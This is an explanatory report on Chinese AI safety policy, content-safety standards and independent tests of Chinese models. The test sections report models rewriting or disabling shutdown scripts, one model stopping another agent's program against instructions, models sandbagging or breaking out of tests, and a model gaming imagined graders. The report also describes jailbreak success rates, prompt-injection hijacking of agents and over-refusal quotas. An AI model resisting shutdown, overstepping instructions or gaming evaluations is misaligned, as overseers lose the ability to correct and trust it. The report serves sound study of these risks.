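### Responsible scaling or single decisions?

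There is a reasonable case for calling the steps at Z.ai and Moonshot responsible scaling. Both companies measured a dangerous skill, decided that an ordinary release would be too risky and changed the release, which is what a policy is supposed to achieve. Companies can also start the practice before they write rules for it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, four years before any company published a frontier safety framework. A company learns from its first delay which partners to trust and how long the tests take, and Z.ai's work on the November framework suggests that some of its staff want to turn that experience into a procedure.

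The evidence fits single decisions better than a rule, which would let outsiders predict what Z.ai would do next. Nobody outside the company can tell what hacking score would delay its next model, or whether a dangerous result in biology would count at all. Moonshot comes closer to having a rule, because its aim is general and applies to future models, but that aim covers only hacking and doesn't define "frontier". Z.ai and Moonshot have thus used parts of responsible scaling and disclosed what they did, but neither has shown that a test result can stop a release.

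Neither step required the companies to give up much, so the steps are weak evidence of a rule. Z.ai could sell access to GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, and Moonshot promised its weights within two weeks of the launch and delivered them on time. A company that warns that its model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model's skill with code. An informal practice at two companies also does little to restrain a third. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash with no safety section in its technical report, though the model beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own hacking test.

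Chinese companies never pledged to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to do so. Some of the four American companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's panel urged Anthropic to reverse the changes in version 3.0 of its policy. It also noted that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment if executives wanted to go ahead.

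The American companies still publish far more, including thresholds, test results and the reasoning behind their decisions, so outsiders can see when they depart from their own policies. But American and Chinese companies differ less than they did in 2024 on whether they would actually stop. The two sides' positions also reinforce each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have all expressed support for a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time and can verify that the others have stopped. Until a Chinese developer publishes a level at which it would stop, the American companies are unlikely to have to act on that support.

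## What do Chinese safety standards and state testers require?

In China, a failed safety test can keep a chatbot off the market, but the test is almost entirely about content safety. It checks whether answers are politically forbidden, discriminatory, harmful to other people's rights or badly wrong. Official guidance also covers deception, loss of control and weapons, and a state-affiliated institute added these subjects to its benchmark in 2026. But companies don't have to follow the guidance or take the institute's tests.

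### Registration with the internet regulator

The binding rules start with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect that August, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. Under Article 17, a company must register any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and assess its security. This covers almost any chatbot open to the public.

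The standards committee TC260 set out the assessment in its February 2024 guideline, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). A company that wants to register a service should run the tests in the guideline and submit a report. If it builds the service on someone else's model, that model must already be registered.

The guideline became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, as a catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) confirms. A company could therefore, in theory, show in some other way that its service is safe, but ignoring the standard would be a considerable risk because it exists to support registration. The standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that officials can enforce all of its stricter demands while Chinese companies compete so fiercely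 and replace their models so quickly.

Developers know these requirements well because they helped write them. Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu contributed to the 2024 guideline. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the full text of the national standard, lists Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax among its drafters.

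### The test procedure

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all of them, in every language its service supports, and update the collection at least once a month.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
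| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Wrong or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose which risks the other 870 questions cover.

It also needs two smaller collections of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer even though they touch on delicate subjects. The second collection catches models that stay safe by refusing too much. Testers then draw random samples and apply these limits:

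| What testers check | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the main questions, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers to the main questions, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The training data must also pass checks. Before collecting text from a website or other source, a company must check a sample, and it can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers 29 of the 31 risks. It must then filter everything it collects. After that, people check at least 4,000 items, and 96% of them must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that portion must be clean.

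Chinese companies therefore already need staff and software to filter training data, so Moonshot was applying a familiar procedure to a new subject when it removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Other requirements apply after launch. The company must watch for malicious inputs, suspend users who keep entering forbidden content, and repeat its safety assessment after every important update. It must also regularly inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make it misbehave.

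### A model that fails

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot with the smallest permitted samples. Human reviewers find one of the 31 risks in 70 of 1,000 answers, and software finds one in 85 of 1,000. The chatbot scores 93% and 91.5%, passing both checks. It also refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse, five more than required.

But it refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, and the limit is 15. It therefore fails this part of the assessment under the standard, even though its other three results were good.

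The company retrains the model to refuse less often. It now refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, but also only 281 of those it should refuse, four too few to pass. The model has to learn to tell, say, a question about an ethnic minority's customs from a request for a slogan that stirs up hatred against that minority, because making it more or less cautious on all questions won't help.

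Because the pass marks are averages, a model can pass despite a serious weakness. If a company wrote 50 of its 2,000 main questions about terrorism, about 25 would appear in a sample of 1,000. A model that answered all 25 badly and everything else well would score 97.5%. It could also pass the refusal test. With the minimum of 20 terrorism questions out of 500, about 12 would appear in the sample, and a model that answered those but refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96%. A separate clause requires models to refuse obviously extreme requests, and a regulator would probably notice such a model. Still, averages are a poor measure of frontier risk, because one correct set of instructions for a biological weapon could do more harm than hundreds of rude answers.

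The sampling rules don't call for jailbreaks or repeated attempts either, so a company can meet them with plain questions. But the standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any further processing, so a filter shouldn't count towards the 90%. By that measure, R1 would fall short on DeepSeek's published figures, because unsafe answers to plain questions stayed below 10% only with the filter. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek wrote those questions for its own list of topics and R1 came out before the standard. If regulators apply the definition literally, companies have to train content safety into the model itself, and anyone who downloads the weights gets some of it too.

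### Political content

The group called "socialist core values" covers incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography, harmful falsehoods and anything else the law forbids. Companies must screen for these subjects more thoroughly than for others. Each company needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in this group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The standard sets no minimum for the other three groups.

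A model can't meet the standard by refusing to discuss politics. The test questions it should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, with at least 20 questions on each. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever a user mentions the Communist Party would soon exceed the 5% limit on refusals. The model's answers must also contain none of the 31 risks. Meeting both requirements takes more political training than enforcing a list of banned words, which helps explain why Alibaba gave its guard model a separate category for politically sensitive topics.

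The list of 31 risks doesn't mention cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception or loss of control. A question about making a pathogen might fit under terrorism or endangering someone's health, but a company can meet every quota without writing such a question.

The earlier guideline, TC260-003, told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. This was a general instruction without a pass mark. The national standard, which companies use to register their products, left these frontier risks out. TC260 may have thought they belonged in the broader framework it had begun publishing in the meantime.

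### Three versions of the governance framework

TC260 has published its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework describes risks and recommends measures against them. It isn't mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

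| Version | Released | Main content | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Principles, types of risk and general countermeasures | AI might become self-aware and escape human control |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Risk grading and more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life | Self-awareness again, with kill switches among the measures |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | AI agents, robots and automated cyberattacks | Models that deceive testers, resist shutdown or improve themselves |

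TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which was meant to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers, already covered both loss of control and biological misuse. It included the danger that AI could help someone obtain knowledge about nuclear or biochemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Official concern about both subjects goes back at least to February 2024, the date of TC260-003.

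Geopolitechs compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 recommended, for example, that developers be able to restore an earlier version of a model and that companies check outside tools for security flaws before using them. It also introduced principles for grading risks, one of the two main changes according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

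The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), describes misalignment much more concretely. It warns that, to finish a task, a model may take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation. It also warns that models may deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports that some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after an order to stop. Others performed worse on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable.

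In the preface, TC260 adds that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and asks whether progress could outpace human foresight and control. It also wants researchers to work on shared international rules for catastrophic risks. In 2024, TC260 treated loss of control as a distant scenario about self-aware machines, but two years later it treats it as something that testers have already seen in a mild form.

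Version 3.0 is fairly even-handed about open and closed models. It notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy. But it also criticises closed models, because their makers alone set the safety rules and outsiders can hardly check them.

The officials who presented version 3.0 want companies to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results, and regulators to carry out spot checks. According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), one of them, Wang Zhiwei of a CAC technical centre, admitted that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These are more basic things to test than deception or self-replication. If testers can't yet check them routinely, binding tests for misalignment are unlikely soon.

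### The new working group

TC260 could turn parts of the framework into standards with pass marks, as it did for content. On 20 March 2026 it set up a working group for AI safety, WG9, to lead such work. According to Concordia AI, most of TC260's AI safety standards had until then been drafted by a group that also dealt with quantum computing and other new technologies.

Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group. His four deputies come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, the industry ministry's think tank, a police research institute and a state centre for evaluating information security. At the first meeting, Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks and to explore whether countries could recognise each other's test results.

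TC260's priorities for 2026 are more modest. They are grading AI applications, measuring how mature a company's security is, chatbots that imitate people, AI agents, guardrails and data protection. Work on agents and guardrails could help prevent some kinds of loss of control, but the list doesn't include biological weapons or deception.

TC260 seems able to move quickly when a risk is visible. In early February 2026, the industry ministry warned about security flaws in OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. By April, TC260 had drafted a guide on installing, configuring, using and removing it safely. Frontier risks haven't yet caused similar public alarm in China, so standards for them may take longer.

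### CAICT's benchmark

The think tank represented in the working group, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is also one of the country's main state-backed testers of AI models. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. The first version included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucinations. In results CAICT published later, all 15 models tested made things up more than 10% of the time.

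CAICT expanded the benchmark on 10 February 2026. Version 2.0 keeps the original tests of content safety, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. It adds tests for AI agents and for industries such as energy and finance. It also adds a frontier safety category, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

The new category has so far led to little actual testing. The first results of 2026 concerned agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many couldn't reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI found it unclear when CAICT would test the frontier risks systematically and publish the results.

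Taking part is also voluntary. CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026 and planned to issue certificates and publish results afterward, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that does badly may not get a certificate, but it doesn't lose permission to offer its product.

CAICT itself doesn't seem to regard loss of control as urgent. In a November 2025 report, it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely in the near future. The report didn't discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, described the omission as surprising because CAICT's president had previously stressed the importance of these risks.

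### Fifteen coding models

CAICT's most revealing published results come from July 2025, when it released security evaluations of 15 open-source models for writing code. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Zhipu's GLM models and two came from DeepSeek. CAICT checked whether the models made errors and whether they would help with malware, and gave each one an overall rating:

| Rating | Number of models |
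|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

The models did poorly on the misuse tests. When testers without expert knowledge asked for attack code in ordinary language, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attacks. When testers supplied existing code and asked for a malicious version, the models resisted only 53.7% of the time.

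These figures measure the models' willingness to help more than their skill, since working attack code can be simple and CAICT's test doesn't show whether the models could break into a well-defended network. The results still suggest that meeting the national content safety requirements does little to stop models from helping with cyberattacks, although CAICT tested downloadable models rather than the companies' registered services.

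CAICT didn't name the two high-risk models, so customers can't avoid them and their makers face little public pressure. American and British testers usually name the models they criticise. The models CAICT tested were also already public, so the tests came too late to affect their release.

CAICT's concern with content safety also affects how it views newer models. CAICT and Ant Group examined DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought and found sensitive content in 6% of them, which CAICT called "a new type of content security risk". An American or British tester would be more likely to check the same text for signs of deception.

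### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

China has no single body like Britain's AISI or America's CAISI. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory run tests, and TC260 writes standards. In international discussions, the nearest equivalent has been the China AI Safety & Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in 2025.

CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT. In July 2025 it hosted a safety meeting at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and two other Turing Award winners took part. CAICT and several partners presented an updated set of voluntary commitments there, which now mention frontier risks (汪, 2025, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*).

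CnAISDA may not remain China's main vehicle for AI safety diplomacy. Geopolitechs predicted in September 2025 that the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body proposed by China, would replace it. Framework 3.0 supports that prediction by naming the new organisation as a platform for international cooperation on AI safety.

### What comes from abroad?

Foreign influence is easiest to see in the guidance and in CAICT's work. A CAICT report on safety governance cites a German study of jailbreaks, Stanford University's AI Index and a list by OWASP, an international group of security specialists, of the ten most critical weaknesses of language models. Framework 3.0 doesn't name the sources of its examples, but its example of a disabled shutdown script matches an experiment with OpenAI models that the American group Palisade Research published in 2025. Deception and loss of control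 were standard subjects of misalignment research abroad before CAICT added them to its benchmark.

The national standard looks much more domestic. It cites only Chinese standards and regulations, and its political risks, keyword quotas and questions about China's system have no equivalent in the American or British frameworks. Its methods are less distinctive, since developers everywhere use question sets, classifiers and measures of excessive refusal. CAICT similarly finds that Chinese and foreign benchmarks test models in overlapping ways, but that foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones concentrate on domestic laws, policies and values.

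Chinese officials and researchers have adopted foreign ideas about frontier risk but haven't made them part of the registration system, the only point at which a test can stop a product. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, China's approach to frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and relies mostly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government.

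Some Chinese lawyers want to change this. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed giving the State Council, China's cabinet, the power to suspend the development or deployment of extremely dangerous AI. His institute's draft of a national AI law would also make developers monitor and assess catastrophic risks. But in spring 2026 it was still unclear whether the government would pass any such law.

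TC260 could more simply extend the existing test by adding biological weapons and cyberattacks to the 31 risks and requiring a separate pass mark for each. Companies already have the staff and procedures to write the questions. This would improve refusals but wouldn't measure what a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. The standard also defines a service provider as someone who offers AI through a chat window, a programming interface or similar means, and contains no test for publishing weights. A company could therefore pass every test for its chatbot and still release weights that help with an attack after a little fine-tuning.

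## How well do Chinese models' safeguards hold in independent tests?

Chinese models' safeguards have had mixed results in independent tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it never refused to build attacks when the task looked like ordinary security research. In spring 2026, simple jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro almost every time. The model did much better after an update in August, though determined attackers could still get past its safeguards. American models generally refuse more, partly because their developers run extra filters that a downloaded model lacks.

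Most of the evidence comes from outside tests because Chinese companies publish few safety test results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

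### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 without publishing any results on its safeguards. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, finished its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) three weeks later. The report compares the model with GPT-5.5, three versions of Claude Opus and two Chinese competitors, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4.

| What CAISI tested | Method | Result for GLM-5.2 |
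|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, alone and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
| Building attacks on software | 10 tasks with up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Private question set, with and without public jailbreaks | Answered more often than the American models, less often than the other Chinese ones |
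| Hijacking with public attacks | The best of 31 attacks for each situation | No successful hijacking |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | Software that searches for attacks suited to each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American ones |

GLM-5.2's refusals of hacking requests seem to depend on whether the user states a harmful purpose. CAISI included a harmful purpose in each of its 30 requests. In the ten attack-building tasks, the model instead received a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and had to develop the most powerful attack it could. Security researchers do this work legitimately, so helping isn't always wrong, but a safeguard that depends on users stating a harmful purpose won't stop attackers who hide theirs.

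The jailbreak results are better. GLM-5.2 often gave less detailed answers when asked with a public jailbreak than when asked plainly. This is some evidence that Z.ai has trained the model against known attacks, although the company hasn't described such training.

In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and included more relevant detail. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the test shows that GLM-5.2's refusals are weaker, but not how much its answers would help someone make a weapon.

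An attacker hijacks an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email, calendar entry or document, which the agent then follows instead of its user's. CAISI tested for this in a simulated office where agents handled all three. GLM-5.2's good results may reflect commercial pressure, because hijacking directly harms the customers who deploy the developer's model as an agent, whereas helping to attack a stranger's software harms people who aren't customers.

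### How capable is a model that doesn't refuse?

A model's willingness to help with an attack matters more if it's good at attacking. To combine different hacking tests into one measure, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

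A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI rescales ability so that each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model 400 points stronger would have ten-to-one odds of solving the same task, or a 91% chance.

On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, similarly places the model near GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but finds it less reliable. GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a suite of long attacks, although it often completed the early stages.

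SaferAI, a safety non-profit, also found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology, but its tests showed the model refusing less than CAISI's did. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

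The two testers' findings are probably compatible. CAISI also recorded no refusals when it gave GLM-5.2 hacking tasks without an openly malicious purpose, and a model has less reason to refuse dual-use biology questions than questions that mention a weapon. CAICT's 2025 tests, in which Chinese coding models often wrote attack code on request, are consistent with this.

Claude's caution can also hinder defenders, who may get the same refusals as attackers when they ask whether a flaw is dangerous. Still, GLM-5.2 could be more useful to a criminal even though Claude is more capable. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI made this point when he said "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk".

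### Kimi K3 on a simulated network

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI published their joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before the planned release of its weights. They found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop attacks or break into a network.

The simulated company network had about 20 computers. The testers gave Kimi K3 a way in and set it a 32-step attack, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once, while the two best publicly available American models had done so six and seven times out of ten.

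The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Real networks are often harder targets than the simulation, which had a deliberate route to the goal, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. TechInformed points out that the steps also differ in difficulty, so reaching step 17 doesn't necessarily mean a model has done half the work.

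Kimi K3 did worse at building attacks on individual programs. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, the benchmark from which CAISI took its ten tasks for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint test and 21% in CAISI's earlier one, so Kimi K3's lead is larger than the difference between GLM-5.2's two scores. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code it chose on the target. The strongest models did this in 20 of 41 tasks on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap.

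In the joint test, nothing in Kimi K3 or its hosting stopped the institutes from running the tasks. The test doesn't show that American models would have refused the same tasks. The institutes switched off the American developers' external filters to measure the models' full abilities, which is sensible for a capability test but means the results can't be used to compare safeguards.

Moonshot released the weights afterwards. According to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026), AISI had warned that same month that defenders had little time to prepare before the best hacking skills of the time became available without closed models' safeguards. By October, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks. Weak safeguards had become more dangerous within three months because the model was much more capable.

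### DeepSeek V4 Pro before and after its update

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. In May, the American research group FAR.AI reported that attackers with little skill could bypass the model's safeguards in 98–100% of attempts. *Security Stress Test* (2026) covers hacking, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the safeguards failed in all these areas. One jailbreak that worked on the previous model still worked unchanged, although it was public.

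Neo Research, a safety testing company in Singapore, also found that a jailbreak in circulation for three years worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Developers can easily find old public jailbreaks and train against them, so these failures suggest that DeepSeek either neglected basic red-teaming or did it and released the model anyway.

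The update of 13 August was much safer. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess it, and Concordia AI compared it with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes the assessment's 36 evaluations. Sixteen measured dangerous capabilities, 13 measured how the model tends to behave, and seven measured how well it resists attacks.

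V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested: hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It could help users find and exploit software flaws, but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In some biological tasks, such as troubleshooting laboratory experiments, it did better than the human experts it was compared with.

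The safeguards were still fragile. When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale. Adding external guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. As with R1 in 2025, people who download the model have to add much of the protection themselves.

Concordia AI also tested whether V4 Pro would let someone shut it down. The model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with roots in Tsinghua University, found similar behaviour in the October version of DeepSeek's smaller model, V4.1 Flash. It ran 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent. In the shutdown test, the model disabled the software in 39% of runs after a warning that shutdown was imminent.

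The figure fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told V4.1 Flash to allow the shutdown, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). This drop suggests that the model was mainly putting its task ahead of an unstated expectation. Fangcun's researchers similarly concluded that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". But in another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory even though the testers had told it not to interfere.

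### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Individual tests are hard to compare over time because each tester uses different tasks. Concordia AI has tried to solve this with its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which since 2025 has applied the same benchmarks to models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The benchmarks cover hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

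In each area, a model gets a capability score for what it could help someone do and a safety score for how well it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or stays honest. A risk index combines the two, rising with capability and falling with safety, so a strong model with good safeguards can have a lower index than a weaker one that answers everything.

The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest risk index on record had risen over the previous year by 31% in hacking, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Reasoning models contributed to this because they were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. The GPT and Claude families had low indices throughout. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in all areas except loss of control, while Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology.

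Concordia AI also tried 31 jailbreak methods on the models. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. The models as a group did poorly on honesty, where 30% scored below 50.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The finding covers developers in several countries, but it fits the Chinese evidence well. Developers can improve refusals by collecting harmful questions and training on them, a procedure Chinese companies already know from the national registration test. They have no equally simple way to make models honest or willing to accept shutdown.

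In its July 2026 update, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at the same time, so changes in the method may explain part of the rise. The update doesn't necessarily contradict the progress on misuse reported in May, because the index also rises with capability, and models can get better at hacking faster than they get better at refusing to do it.

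### What happens when models recognise a test?

All these results apply to ordinary use only if models behave the same way in tests. To check this, Neo Research measured how often each model recognised that it was being tested and adjusted its response. It used a version of an Anthropic misalignment test that puts a model in a fictional situation threatening its goals or continued operation.

Kimi K2.6 did so in 60% of cases, GLM 5.1 in 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 17%. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate, at nearly 80%. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low figure to weaker reasoning, so it isn't necessarily good news. V4 Pro's chain of thought showed that it recognised the fictional situation, but it didn't consistently act on this.

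These differences can distort a safety ranking. Suppose three models would each misbehave in 30% of real situations, but never when they recognise a test. A model that recognises 17% of tests would misbehave in about 25% of them, one that recognises 60% in 12%, and one that recognises 80% in 6%. The third model would look four times as safe as the first, though all three are equally dangerous in use. Real models won't follow such a simple rule, but the example shows why a good score on a misalignment test means little without a measure of how often the model recognised that it was being tested.

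Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. If it treats a shutdown scenario as a story, it may act as a rebellious machine because that seems to fit the story. Concordia AI saw frequent signs of recognition in its shutdown tests and advises caution in interpreting the results. Fangcun also found that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognize that it was being tested. The figures of 40% and 39% may therefore be too high or too low.

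Tests of misuse are more robust, because usable instructions for an attack are just as dangerous whether or not the model suspected a test. FAR.AI's jailbreaks and CAISI's attack-building tasks therefore remain good evidence that safeguards failed. Good results are less certain, since a model might refuse more often when it suspects a test.

Kimi K3 seems to suspect tests everywhere, which makes its mentions of tests harder to interpret. The biotechnology company LatchBio read transcripts from 2,544 runs of the model on biological research tasks. It reported in *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* that the model spent much of its time working out what a "grader" would want, even when there was no grader. A model with this habit may behave much the same in tests and in ordinary use, so counting how often it mentions a test could exaggerate how differently it behaves when tested.

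Non-Chinese models also show evaluation awareness. OpenAI acknowledges that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models, and UK AISI calls it a key issue for evaluations in general. AISI also found that every model it tested would sometimes cheat to reach a goal, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Neo Research's co-founder, Clement Neo, sees the difference between countries in how their laboratories have responded. Anthropic and other Western laboratories have researched this kind of risk extensively, while Chinese laboratories have concentrated on capability benchmarks.

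### Are the comparisons fair?

Nearly every tester has some interest in the result. CAISI is part of the US government, which was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models in July 2026. But CAISI still published GLM-5.2's strong results on hijacking and said the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Irregular's similar estimate of the model's hacking ability is another reason to trust CAISI's figures.

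Anthropic (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 for misaligned behaviour alongside its own models and those of other American companies. Anthropic competes with the other developers, so independent confirmation would be especially useful.

Concordia AI, by contrast, has ties to two of the developers whose models it compared. DeepSeek paid it for the V4 Pro assessment, and it wrote its framework for open-weight models with staff of Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3. DeepSeek had no control over the findings, and some are embarrassing, such as the 40% figure for shutdown. Still, a tester that hopes for further contracts has a reason to be tactful. Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek for its tests of V4.1 Flash.

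Working with a developer also has advantages, such as the chance to test a model before its release. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Fangcun and another safety company, Alice, tested Tencent's Hy4 before its release in November. A tester who finds a serious flaw at that stage can still prevent harm, provided the developer is willing to delay the launch.

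The comparison between countries depends most on whether models are tested with external safeguards. In its tests of refusals and hijacking, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' filters switched on, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without filters. This is a realistic comparison for someone choosing between an American service and a downloaded Chinese model. But it doesn't show how well each company trained its model to refuse, because the American scores include the filters' effect.

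CAISI could have separated the effect of filters from the effect of training. It had versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters switched off for its capability tests, and could have given them the same harmful requests. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether some of GLM-5.2's apparent weakness in biology comes from missing filters rather than poorer training.

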